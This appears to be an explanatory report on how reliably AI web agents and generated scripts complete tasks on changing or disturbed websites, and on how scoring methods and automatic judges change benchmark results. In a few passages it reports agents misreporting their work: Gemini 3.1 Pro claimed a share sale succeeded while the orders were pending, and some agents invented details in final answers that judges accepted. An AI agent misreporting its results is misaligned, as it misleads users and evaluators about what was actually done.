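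The most damaging common disturbance was a false confirmation, in which the site responded as if it had saved a change but had not. Agents failed 70 percent of the runs with this disturbance, although they could discover the problem by looking again. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, received the false confirmation and ended the task at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

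AI agents seem to be worse at checking whether an action worked than at choosing the right element on a page. Yin and colleagues compared tasks that each contained only one kind of difficulty. Changes that silently failed to save lowered pass rates by 51.5 points, while similar-looking decoys lowered them by 4.8. The difficulties were not assigned at random, so the tasks may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

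An agent can also recover from one problem and then miss the next. On a copy of a share-trading site, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell its worst investment and buy more of its best. When the site returned a server error, the agent switched to another order form. The site then accepted the orders, but neither trade took place. The agent reported that it had "successfully sold" all 92 shares, although the page marked the orders as "pending".

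Yin and colleagues had already told their agents to verify that the task was complete before reporting back, but this general reminder did not prevent the problem. More specific checks may work better. For example, the agent can open the cart after adding a product, or the list of reservations after booking a table. The developers could also require such a check in software, so that the model cannot skip it.

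### From added faults to real websites

Researchers choose how often and how severely these faults occur, so the scores don't estimate performance on ordinary websites. When 35 percent of actions are ignored, about 95 percent of seven-step tasks include at least one ignored action. If a real site ignored 1 percent of actions, only about 7 percent of seven-step tasks would include one. The agents in StressWeb lost 8 points at the 35 percent rate and would presumably lose much less at 1 percent.

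An agent's average score also depends on how often each fault occurs. Pop-ups are common, but few websites require double clicks, apart from tools such as online file managers. If pop-ups appeared in half of all tasks and unannounced double-click buttons in one task in 200, the StressWeb figures imply that pop-ups would lower the average score by about 5.7 points and double clicks by 0.14. This is despite double-click buttons lowering the score far more in the tasks where they appear. An average that counts every condition equally would not show that pop-ups have the larger overall effect.

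The same caution applies to the drop of 22.9 points. Fewer than 40 of the more than 800 disturbances that Yin and colleagues list act on the page in the browser. Most of the others are decoys, false confirmations and outdated responses. False confirmations test whether an agent checks its work, but these are probably much rarer on real sites than in the tests, where they appeared in 16 percent of disturbed runs. Without the three largest groups of disturbances, each model still loses a substantial 10 to 19 points, so the effect doesn't depend on a single unusual fault.

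Other choices make the tests easier than the real web. Bai and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time, but a real page may load slowly, shift and display a cookie notice all at once. A competent user can also overcome most of the disturbances without leaving the site. *AgentHeal* (2026) distinguishes these from hard barriers such as login walls, paywalls and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots. An agent can't get past hard barriers by refreshing or trying again, so it has to find the information elsewhere or tell the user that it can't.

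None of the experiments tested generated scripts. A script with no retries would do badly on a site that ignores a third of its clicks. But a script written to handle the one known pop-up would do so every time, and a late advertisement that confuses an agent might not affect a script at all.

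## Tests on redesigned sites, for agents and for generated scripts

Researchers would need years to test on real websites whether redesigns harm scripts more than they harm agents, and a site's content usually changes along with its design. They instead rebuild old designs or compare archived copies of pages.

### The same site in six designs

Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals for TIMEWARP's encyclopedia, news site and shop. One goal is to order the cheapest nuts in the shop and report the confirmation code. Each goal applies to all six designs, which makes 1,386 tasks. Designs 1 and 2 imitate the early web, 3 and 4 the years that followed, and 5 the present. Design 6 is mostly plain and minimal. People completed 97.1 percent of the test tasks whichever design they used.

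The models received different views of the same pages, including the HTML and a marked screenshot, which had a numbered label on each element the model could use. The figures below are success rates, averaged over three attempts at each of 103 test goals.

| Model and view | Design 1 (oldest) | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 (modern) | Design 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
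| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

Qwen-3 VL did best on the oldest design when it read the HTML, and almost always failed there when it worked from marked screenshots. This difference fits the oldest pages, which have simple code but an awkward appearance. On design 4, the two kinds of input gave similar results.

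The other models showed the same pattern more weakly. The five models that could do at least some of the tasks from HTML all scored higher on design 1 than on design 5, by 0.4 to 7.4 points. The three models that worked from marked screenshots all scored lower on design 1 than on design 5. With only 103 goals, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

Ishmam and Marino conclude that visual agents are more vulnerable to redesigns than agents that read text. Their results for Qwen-3 VL clearly support this, but their results for Gemma are less clear. Gemma's best and worst designs were 7.4 points apart with marked screenshots and 7.2 points apart with HTML. The screenshot scores were lower overall, so a similar gap was a larger proportional change.

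All of these agents also did badly on every design. The best agent without extra training, Qwen-3 4B Thinking with HTML, succeeded in 26.2 to 32.0 percent of attempts, depending on the design. It failed about two-thirds of the time even on its best design, so the choice of design explains only a small part of its failures.

These are small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Ishmam and Marino did not test any leading model in the same way, but they used GPT-5 to produce training examples. People refined a plan with checkpoints for each goal while looking at only one design, and GPT-5 then carried out the plan on all six designs, succeeding in 757 of 768 tasks. This result isn't comparable with the scores in the table, because an ordinary user wouldn't supply such a plan. But it suggests that an unfamiliar design rarely stops a strong model that already has a good plan.

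### Training on one design

Developers can improve a small model by training it to imitate successful runs. Ishmam and Marino tested whether this still helps after a website is redesigned. They trained Qwen-3 4B on GPT-5's runs and gave it the accessibility tree as input.

| Designs used in training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
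| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's score on that design by one point but cut its score on the modern design almost in half. A developer who tested only on the oldest design would see the small improvement and miss the much larger loss.

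Training on five designs worked far better. The model scored 29.7 percent on the sixth design, which it had never seen, compared with 23.0 percent without training. The variety of designs may not be the only reason, because five designs also provide about five times as many training runs as one. Ishmam and Marino found that their method kept improving as they added runs.

Training on one design also hurt some models more than others. Llama-3.1 8B trained on design 5, the modern design, scored 14.6 percent on that design and between 13.6 and 16.5 percent on the others, so it did not specialise in it.

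Retraining a model on a new design can make it worse at designs it learned earlier. When Ishmam and Marino trained two models on design 6 and then on design 1, the models' scores on design 6 fell. A company whose agent has to work on many sites, each redesigned at a different time, would therefore need to keep older designs in the training data.

### How quickly real pages leave a script behind

Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of tasks and recorded actions, gives a rough measure of how fast real websites change. In 2025, Xue and colleagues rechecked 650 of its tasks and found that 47 percent were invalid or had an outdated record of the steps. If tasks expired at a constant rate over about two years, 27 percent of the remaining tasks would expire each year.

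Neither an agent nor a script can complete an invalid task. When a record is outdated, the old steps no longer work, so a script that follows them fails, but an agent may find the new route. Xue and colleagues don't give separate figures for invalid tasks and outdated records, so the 47 percent is an upper limit on the share of tasks that would stop a script but not an agent.

*LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from live websites, includes an example of a change that matters only to a script. It compares a page on the DPLA website in January 2018 with the page at the same address in November 2025. The title, image and link that a scraper would collect are identical, but the layout and the DOM are different, so a scraper written in 2018 could fail to find them.

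Across all the homepages that Kluge and Stocco compared at four-month intervals, all three basic selectors failed for 2,012 of 10,376 elements, or 19 percent. In an older collection, with one to five years between versions, all three failed for 510 of 809 elements, or 63 percent. Both figures exclude buttons, links and other elements that the site owners had removed by the new version.

A script usually needs several elements. If it needs five, and each has a 19 percent chance of becoming unreachable within four months, the script has a 35 percent chance of still being able to reach all five, assuming the failures are independent. In practice failures cluster, so more scripts would survive than this estimate implies. Homepages are also an imperfect guide to booking forms and account pages, which their owners may redesign less often.

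### Generated scripts on simple and complex pages

Few researchers have directly compared generated scripts on static and dynamic pages. Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest in January 2026. They asked language models to write scrapers for four sites with simple pages, including Wikipedia, and seven with complex pages, including CNN and the BBC. They revised the scripts when necessary and also tested two agents.

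| Tool | Simple pages | Complex pages |
|---|---|---|
| Generated script using BeautifulSoup | 93% | 80% |
| Generated script using Scrapy | 82% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent | 100% | 57% |
| Simular.ai agent | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of script did worse on complex pages, but content that JavaScript loads late is probably not the main reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues define complex pages as static ones with features such as nested tables, several columns or changing class names. Late-loading content would also affect both tools alike, so it can't easily explain why one scored 80 percent and the other 20. The models may have written worse code for Scrapy, or the sites may have treated its requests differently.

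The comparison between scripts and agents is even weaker. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a data-extraction task for every tool, but in the prompt they published for the agents, they only ask them to load each homepage and confirm it by a title or keyword. This is much easier than collecting headlines or prices, which makes Claude's 57 percent look worse and Simular's 100 percent less impressive.

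*MacroBench* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested scripts that click and type instead of only reading pages. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote Selenium programs for 681 tasks on seven imitation websites. The models saw parts of each page's HTML and could retry up to twice after seeing what went wrong. Their programs succeeded in 91.3 percent of 2,636 cases.

The success rate was 99.5 percent on a chat site modelled on Discord and 81.5 percent on a video site modelled on TikTok. Kim and Kim attribute the lower score mainly to endless scrolling and content that loads as the user moves down the page. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed between the sites, and the researchers could not determine the cause of most failures. In most of the 229 failures, the program finished without producing the required result.

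Nearly all of the tasks were simple. Only eight of the 2,636 cases were complex, and the models failed all eight. None of the models met Kim and Kim's full standard for code quality, which required programs to wait explicitly for page elements and handle errors. A program without those safeguards can work on a test site that the researchers reset before each run, but fail when pages load slowly.

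Results on live websites were lower. Dhulipala used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write Playwright scripts for the 643 tasks in WebVoyager. The script ran to the end in 78.2 percent of tasks, but it also reached a result that matched the task in only 59.3 percent. About a quarter of the scripts that finished therefore did the wrong thing, and someone checking only for error messages would have counted them as successes.

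Dhulipala also compared the models' planned actions with a correct sequence recorded by a person. The whole sequence matched in 83.6 percent of tasks on BBC News, but in only 51.9 percent on Google Flights and 48.7 percent on Booking.com. Travel sites have calendars, changing prices and menus that update as the user types. But the score for GitHub was also only 52.4 percent, and Dhulipala attributes some mistakes there to crowded controls and nested tabs. A complicated page can be hard to automate even if it hardly changes.

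Better software around a model can improve these results. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) describes a system whose success rate at generating test scripts rose from 55 to 93 percent. The developers attribute the gain to cataloguing how scripts failed and changing the software to prevent those failures, without relying on a more capable model.

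None of these experiments tested the generated scripts again after a redesign. The results show how often a model can write a script that works on the current page, but they are weak evidence of how long the script will keep working. TIMEWARP would make such a test fairly easy, because researchers could write a script for one design and run it on the other five.

### Repairing broken selectors

Selectors are an obvious place to start repairs. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis that attributed 73.6 percent of 1,065 browser test failures to fragile selectors. They also searched 359 open-source projects and found 9,572 selector changes in 211 of them.

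Repairing a selector doesn't always require a language model. Kluge and Stocco tested several versions of Similo, an algorithm that stores an element's properties, such as its text, its position and the text around it, while the old selector still works. When the selector fails, Similo compares the stored properties with those of every element on the new page and chooses the most similar element.

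At four-month intervals, the original Similo found 95.8 percent of the elements that the basic selectors had lost. A tuned version found 98.8 percent, but Kluge and Stocco had tuned it on the same collection of pages. A version they had tuned only on the older collection found 97.3 percent.

Larger changes were harder. With one to five years between versions of a site, the original algorithm found 79.6 percent of the lost elements and the best version of the algorithm found 86.8 percent. A script that runs every week and updates its stored properties each time should therefore be much easier to repair than one restarted after three years.

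A language model did not clearly improve on this method. Another research team had GPT-4 choose among the ten most similar elements, and it picked the right one in 95.0 percent of cases. Kluge and Stocco's best version without a language model reached 95.5 percent on nearly the same test. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may do better, especially when a designer replaces a word with an icon or moves a feature to another page.

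Similo's main weakness is that it always selects an element. On Zoom's redesigned homepage, it selected the "Sign Up Free" button as the match for the "Join" button. A script that accepted this repair would continue without an error and try to create an account instead of joining a meeting.

Some evidence for self-repair is very thin. *Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a system that searches the accessibility tree again when a selector fails. Joseph tried it on a demo shop with one deliberately outdated selector, which the system replaced in less than a second. This demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would work after a real redesign.

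Language models can also replace whole steps, as o3 did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Dhulipala's system repairs scripts while it is still writing them. If a step keeps failing, it goes back to an earlier point and has the model plan the rest again. It did this in 218 of the WebVoyager tasks, and 187 of the resulting scripts ran to the end.

Going back works best when the earlier actions are easy to undo. Across Dhulipala's three benchmarks, recovery succeeded about 90 percent of the time after scrolling, but only 41 percent of the time after submitting or confirming a form. Going back to a booking form, for example, doesn't cancel a reservation that the script has already submitted.

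Automatic repair also needs a trigger. Chundru proposes calling the model when a selector finds nothing, a step fails, or the collected data doesn't have the expected format. These checks would catch a missing price or a word where a number should be, but not a selector that now finds the price of a different product. Chundru describes the repair process as a design and says long-term studies are still needed to show how often it would have to run.

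### Cheap repeats and costly adaptation

On a stable website, a script can be both cheaper and more accurate than an agent. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a real laboratory portal in Brazil. Each had to download mammography and breast ultrasound reports for 69 patients while avoiding duplicates and similar-looking letters, and each did the whole job twice, a week apart. The researchers built the script themselves with Playwright, and the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model.

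| Measure | Playwright script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to collect | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent's results also varied more between the two rounds. But the portal's interface stayed the same, so the agent's flexibility couldn't help it. A stronger model might have matched the script's accuracy, probably at a higher price.

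The script saves about 16 cents per report, but a repair can cancel those savings. Kluge and Stocco cite an industrial study in which repairing a set of browser tests after a new release took 0.6 hours if the selectors used IDs and 3.05 hours if they used XPaths. They put the wages for this work at $26 and $133. At those rates, one repair would cost as much as the script saves on roughly 170 to 850 reports. This is a rough estimate because a single script should take less time to repair than a set of tests.

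Kluge and Stocco's estimate of repair costs is much too high. They calculate that a company with 5,000 XPath selectors and weekly releases would spend about $8.6 million a year. They assume that 26 percent of the selectors break every week, but that is the share that broke over four months.

A repair costs much less if a model can make it. Chundru's models wrote an entire workflow for less than ten cents, which is less than the script saves on one report in the laboratory example. Model fees are then a small part of the cost of a redesign, and the number of wrong results the script produces before anyone notices matters more.

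Some systems combine a script's low running costs with an agent's ability to adapt. In *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), an agent first explores a website and records its pages, controls and the links between them. For each new task, a model uses this record to write a complete program, which then runs without further planning. If a step fails, an agent repairs it and updates the record for later tasks.

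On 655 WebArena tasks, ActionEngine succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code using the same model. ActionEngine was also 3.2 times as fast and cost an eighth as much per task. The savings covered the cost of its initial exploration after 39 to 101 tasks, depending on the site. The WebArena sites keep the same design throughout the benchmark, so the results don't measure how much of the exploration an agent would have to repeat after a redesign.

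ActionEngine had more trouble with tasks that depended on unpredictable search results, even though the site's design was stable. For example, a program can search for a restaurant table at seven and book it if it is available. But if the search returns a mix of earlier times, other branches and a waiting list, the right next step depends on results the model hadn't seen when it wrote the program.

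## Success rates on live websites, and how scoring changes them

On live websites, researchers usually can't check a shop's database to see whether an order is correct, so a person or a program has to read the record of each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Differences in that judgment alone can change a score by more than ten points.

### Online-Mind2Web

In early 2025, developers reported success rates of close to 90 percent on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected that these scores were too high. They tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, their own set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

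| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 61.3% | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% |

Easy tasks take a person at most five steps, and hard ones at least eleven. (Operator's medium and hard scores follow from the averages that Xue and colleagues give for all six agents.)

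The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, were among those who had reported success rates close to 90 percent on WebVoyager. Here it scored 30 percent, slightly less than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

### Shortcuts and a lenient judge

Part of the gap arises because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and checks whether the page contains the answer. It can't fill in a form or choose a filter, but it completed 51 of 100 randomly chosen WebVoyager tasks. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web it completed 22, including one of the 33 hard ones.

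A quick search that finds the right answer serves a user as well as any other method. But an agent that answers this way avoids most of what makes dynamic pages difficult, so its WebVoyager score poorly predicts how well it would handle a calendar or a checkout.

WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that evaluates the screenshots and the agent's final answer, also inflated the scores. When Xue and colleagues tested it on runs from Online-Mind2Web, its verdicts matched people's in 73.9 percent of cases with GPT-4o and 78.7 percent with o4-mini. Agents sometimes invented details in their final answers, and the judge often accepted them, so a false report of success can raise an agent's published score.

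### What the agents got wrong

Xue and colleagues also sorted Operator's failures by type. Errors with filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or leaving out a filter the user had asked for, accounted for 57.7 percent of them. Another 19.6 percent were navigation errors. An agent could make all of these mistakes on a static page.

This is limited evidence against the idea that page changes cause most failures. The categories describe what the agent did wrong, so a filter menu that loaded late could be recorded as a filter error. Pop-ups also played some part. Xue and colleagues name them, along with repeated actions, as the main reason that failed runs took more steps than successful ones. Excluding heavily protected sites and tasks that no longer worked also removed some failures that websites cause.

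*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 122 genuine failures, most on websites and the rest in desktop software. Mistakes in planning or following instructions made up 35 percent, failures to check a result or react to feedback 39 percent, and errors in carrying out a sound plan, such as clicking the wrong control, only 14 percent.

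The largest group, at 30 percent, was runs in which the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A slow or faulty site can start such a loop, but in this example the agent struggled because the page did not change.

### From 61 to 97 percent

Scores on Online-Mind2Web rose quickly. Steel.dev, which provides browsers for AI agents, keeps a list of reported results. Some come from Yutori, which tested its own agent, Navigator, alongside competing agents.

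| Agent | Success rate | Who reported it | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | Xue and colleagues | People |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | Yutori, a competitor | People |
| Navigator | 78.7% | Yutori, its developer | People |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | OpenAI, its developer | A model that reads screenshots |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Browser Use, its developer | An agent that Browser Use built as a judge |

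Much of this rise must be real, since the success rate rose by 17 points while people were still judging the runs. The last two scores, OpenAI's 93 percent and the 97 percent Browser Use reported in March 2026, are harder to interpret. They differ by only 12 of the 300 tasks, and Steel.dev warns against comparing them directly because the judges differ. OpenAI has not published the records of its runs.

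Even the number of tasks behind a score isn't always clear. Another developer reported 90.53 percent for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6. Scoring each of 300 tasks once as pass or fail can't produce that figure, so the developer must have left out some tasks or combined several runs.

HAL, a project based at Princeton University, reports a much lower figure. It runs many agents with the same test software and records their costs (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The best result on HAL's page for this benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.33 percent, for SeeAct with GPT-5.

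The difference between 42 and 97 percent mainly reflects HAL's older models and agent software rather than exaggeration. HAL's newest model for this benchmark dates from August 2025, and its team has paused updates to work on measuring reliability. The choice of software made a large difference even within HAL's tests, where GPT-5 scored 42.33 percent in SeeAct and 32.00 percent in Browser Use. HAL's result is best read as a score for 2025 models in freely available software.

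Small differences in HAL's ranking mean little. Each entry comes from one run of 300 tasks, so a score near 42 percent has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. The second-best entry, at 40 percent, could easily come first if HAL repeated the test.

Steel.dev's list has no Online-Mind2Web scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. With scores this close to 100 percent, the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents, and developers have turned to harder tasks. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports results on the company's own set of 100 live-site tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 80 and GPT-5.5 completed 68, both in the company's open-source software. Fable's failures included wrong facts, sources it couldn't reach or search properly, and answers its own research didn't fully support.

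### How much the judge matters

Xue and colleagues built an automatic judge called WebJudge to avoid the weaknesses of WebVoyager's judge. It first lists what the task requires, then picks out the screenshots relevant to those requirements, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't use the agent's final answer. The table compares its verdicts with human verdicts on the same runs.

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
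|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |

Changing the model inside the judge moved Operator's score by 13.5 points, although Operator had done nothing differently.

An overall score can also look accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong. With o4-mini, WebJudge's verdicts differed from human verdicts on about 49 of Operator's 300 runs. The published rates imply that it passed about 20 runs that people had judged failures, and failed about 29 that people had judged successes. These errors nearly cancel, so Operator's overall success rate is only three percentage points too low. With GPT-4o, about 43 of the 55 errors were in Operator's favour, so the rate is more than ten points too high.

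These error rates matter most for very high scores. WebJudge with o4-mini wrongly rejected about 16 percent of Operator's successes. If it were equally strict with other agents, even a perfect agent would score only about 84 percent. A score of 97 percent therefore requires a more accurate or more lenient judge, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The choice of judge can change which agent ranks higher. In Yutori's tests, Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 when people judged the results (61.0 percent to 55.0 percent), but lower when the automatic judge WebJudge was used (47.7 percent to 59.3 percent).

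Sandbox benchmarks can avoid some of these problems by checking the website's data with a program, but such programs also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task, and in another 7, the task was impossible, for instance because a search engine no longer worked. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the program rejected its answer.

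Suppose an agent scores 60 percent on a benchmark, and the recorded failures contain the same share of errors. Counting the wrongly rejected successes and removing the impossible tasks would raise the score to about 65 percent. The true score could still be below 60 percent, because Dong and colleagues didn't check whether any recorded successes were wrong.

People aren't perfect judges either. Two groups of human reviewers in this audit agreed with each other on 85.6 percent of 104 runs, about the same as WebJudge's rate of agreement with people. However, the audit's runs were unusually hard to judge because two AI models had disagreed on most of them.

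### Tasks that change something on a website

Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager mostly test whether an agent can find information. Users also want agents to book tables, buy groceries and apply for jobs. These tasks are hard to test on real websites because each success would create a real order or application.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. A person first completed each task to identify the message that the browser sends when the user presses the final button. When an agent reaches that point, the software records the message and blocks it before the website receives it. An automatic judge then compares the agent's run with the person's.

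Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3 percent of the 153 tasks. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 9.8 percent and GPT-5.4 6.5 percent. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and at least one model failed each of the others.

OpenAI reported 93 percent for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, but the model succeeded in only ten of its 153 ClawBench runs. The difficulty of the tasks can't explain the whole difference. Every model in ClawBench worked through the same agent software, OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its runs itself, after few actions on average. Stopping early can't explain the whole difference either, because GPT-5.4 completed at most ten of the other 68 runs, or 15 percent.

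For six of the eight models, a large share of failures came from runs in which the agent reached the last confirmation step but never submitted anything. In the restaurant example, the agent would fill in the whole form but not press "Reserve". Some users would welcome that caution, especially for a large purchase, but ClawBench counts it as a failure because the user asked the agent to complete the task. Other runs failed because websites blocked the agent.

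The automatic judge probably didn't cause the low scores. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-scoring model, and might have favoured its own runs, but Sonnet's score rose slightly to 34.6 percent when people judged the same runs. GPT-5.4's score also rose, to 8.5 percent.

In a newer version of the benchmark, checking the contents of a form as well as its submission cut the success rate by more than half. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, the project's public ranking, gives two scores for 130 newer tasks. The only entry, a model called Owl Alpha, sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks (48.46 percent), but the contents were also correct in only 24 (18.46 percent). A judge that looked only for a submitted form would have passed the other 39 too, although the agent may have entered the wrong delivery address or ordered the wrong item.

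### Long tasks on several websites

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests longer tasks, based largely on people's real browsing histories. In one, a Canadian living in the United States wants to visit Japan and needs to know how to renew a passport, whether they need a visa and which travel insurance to buy. The 200 tasks run on live websites, mostly involve reading and comparing, and average 6.1 separate requirements.

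Jang and colleagues scored the runs in three ways. They used the automatic judge from Online-Mind2Web, which gives one verdict for each run. They also had a language model check each requirement separately, then calculated the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement and the average share of requirements it met.

| Scoring method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
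| One verdict for the whole run | 37.0% | 21.5% | 15.5% |
| All requirements met | 44.5% | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| Average share of requirements met | 68.9% | 55.4% | 38.4% |

Someone could truthfully report a success rate of 37 or 69 percent for the same Opus 4.6 runs, depending on the scoring method. The middle figure is the best estimate of how often it completed the task. On 120 of its runs, checking each requirement matched human judges' results on 92.6 percent of tasks, compared with 75.2 percent for a single verdict.

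The mix of tasks affects the score as much as the method does. Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 97.8 percent of easy tasks, 71.7 percent of medium ones and 11.0 percent of hard ones. More than half the tasks are hard. With equal numbers of each kind, its score would have been 60 percent instead of 44.5.

The failures on hard tasks had more to do with managing a long job than with unstable pages. Opus 4.6 often kept researching until it reached the 100-step limit, sometimes without starting the document the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a good plan but stopped after a few steps. Neither model made any scored progress on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums.

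Both models sometimes found workarounds when a page didn't work. In 23 runs, GPT-5.4 opened the source code of a product page that hadn't displayed properly and read details such as stock and sizes there. A person would be unlikely to think of this, and a script could do it only if its author had foreseen the problem.

### Full completion and partial credit

The difference between finishing a task and making progress on it is even larger in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and combine desktop programs with websites. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The benchmark doesn't test live sites. The researchers host copies of all 31 websites themselves, partly so that layouts don't change and agents don't get blocked.

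Each task has about 27 checkpoints. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the *binary* score is the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the *partial* score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The benchmark's developers introduced partial scores because an agent that does nothing and an agent that misses only the last step get the same binary score on a task.

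In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave Opus 4.8's score as 72.6 percent. That is a partial score, so it is better compared with 54.8 percent. A reader who compared it with 20.6 percent would wrongly conclude that agents had become more than three times as successful in three months. Even the comparison with 54.8 percent isn't exact, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access.

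Other results give an idea of how many tasks GPT-6 Astra finished. Some come from the leaderboard of the data company Snorkel AI, and others from developers' own reports that Steel.dev collected.

| System | Binary score | Partial score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, highest effort | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
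| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, second-highest effort | 33.3% | 73.1% | Leaderboard |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped to develop the benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Leaderboard |

The three systems with partial scores between 69 and 74 percent fully completed 28 to 39 percent of the tasks. If GPT-6 Astra is similar, it completed about a third. This estimate is rough because the systems ran under different conditions, and a higher partial score doesn't always mean more completed tasks. Muse Spark, for example, completed more tasks than Simular Sai despite a lower partial score.

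Partial credit helps developers see whether a model is improving, but it's less useful to someone who needs a completed expense claim, since a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim.

Limits on the number of steps can also change how models compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 20.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of 150 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* reports almost equal scores, 49.5 and 49.1 percent, with a limit of 500. GPT-5.5 can perform several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 performed one at a time in this comparison and needed an average of 318 steps.

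Ten of the tasks change while the agent is working, for example when a new email alters what it has to do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned partial scores between 45 and 47 percent on these tasks, only a few points below their overall scores. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, and an agent can earn partial credit for work it did before the change. Still, the result fits the evidence from live sites that capable agents have plenty of trouble even when nothing changes.

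### Success on every attempt

Researchers can measure reliability with *pass^k*, which counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it in all *k* attempts. Wu and colleagues used the more generous *pass@k*, which requires only one success.

For a single task that an agent completes with probability *p*, and with independent attempts, pass^k is p^k. To estimate it, researchers can run the task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate is then the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the attempts:

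C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, for example, the estimate for three attempts is 56/120, or 47 percent.

An agent's average success rate across a whole benchmark doesn't determine its pass^k. An agent that scores 60 percent might complete the same 60 percent of tasks every time, so its pass^3 would also be 60 percent. Or it might have a 60 percent chance on every task, so its pass^3 would be only 22 percent. If attempts are independent, pass^3 must be between 22 and 60 percent.

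| Average success rate | Range for pass^3 | Range for pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench) | 4–33% | Near 0–33% |
| 61.3% (Operator on Online-Mind2Web) | 23–61% | 1–61% |
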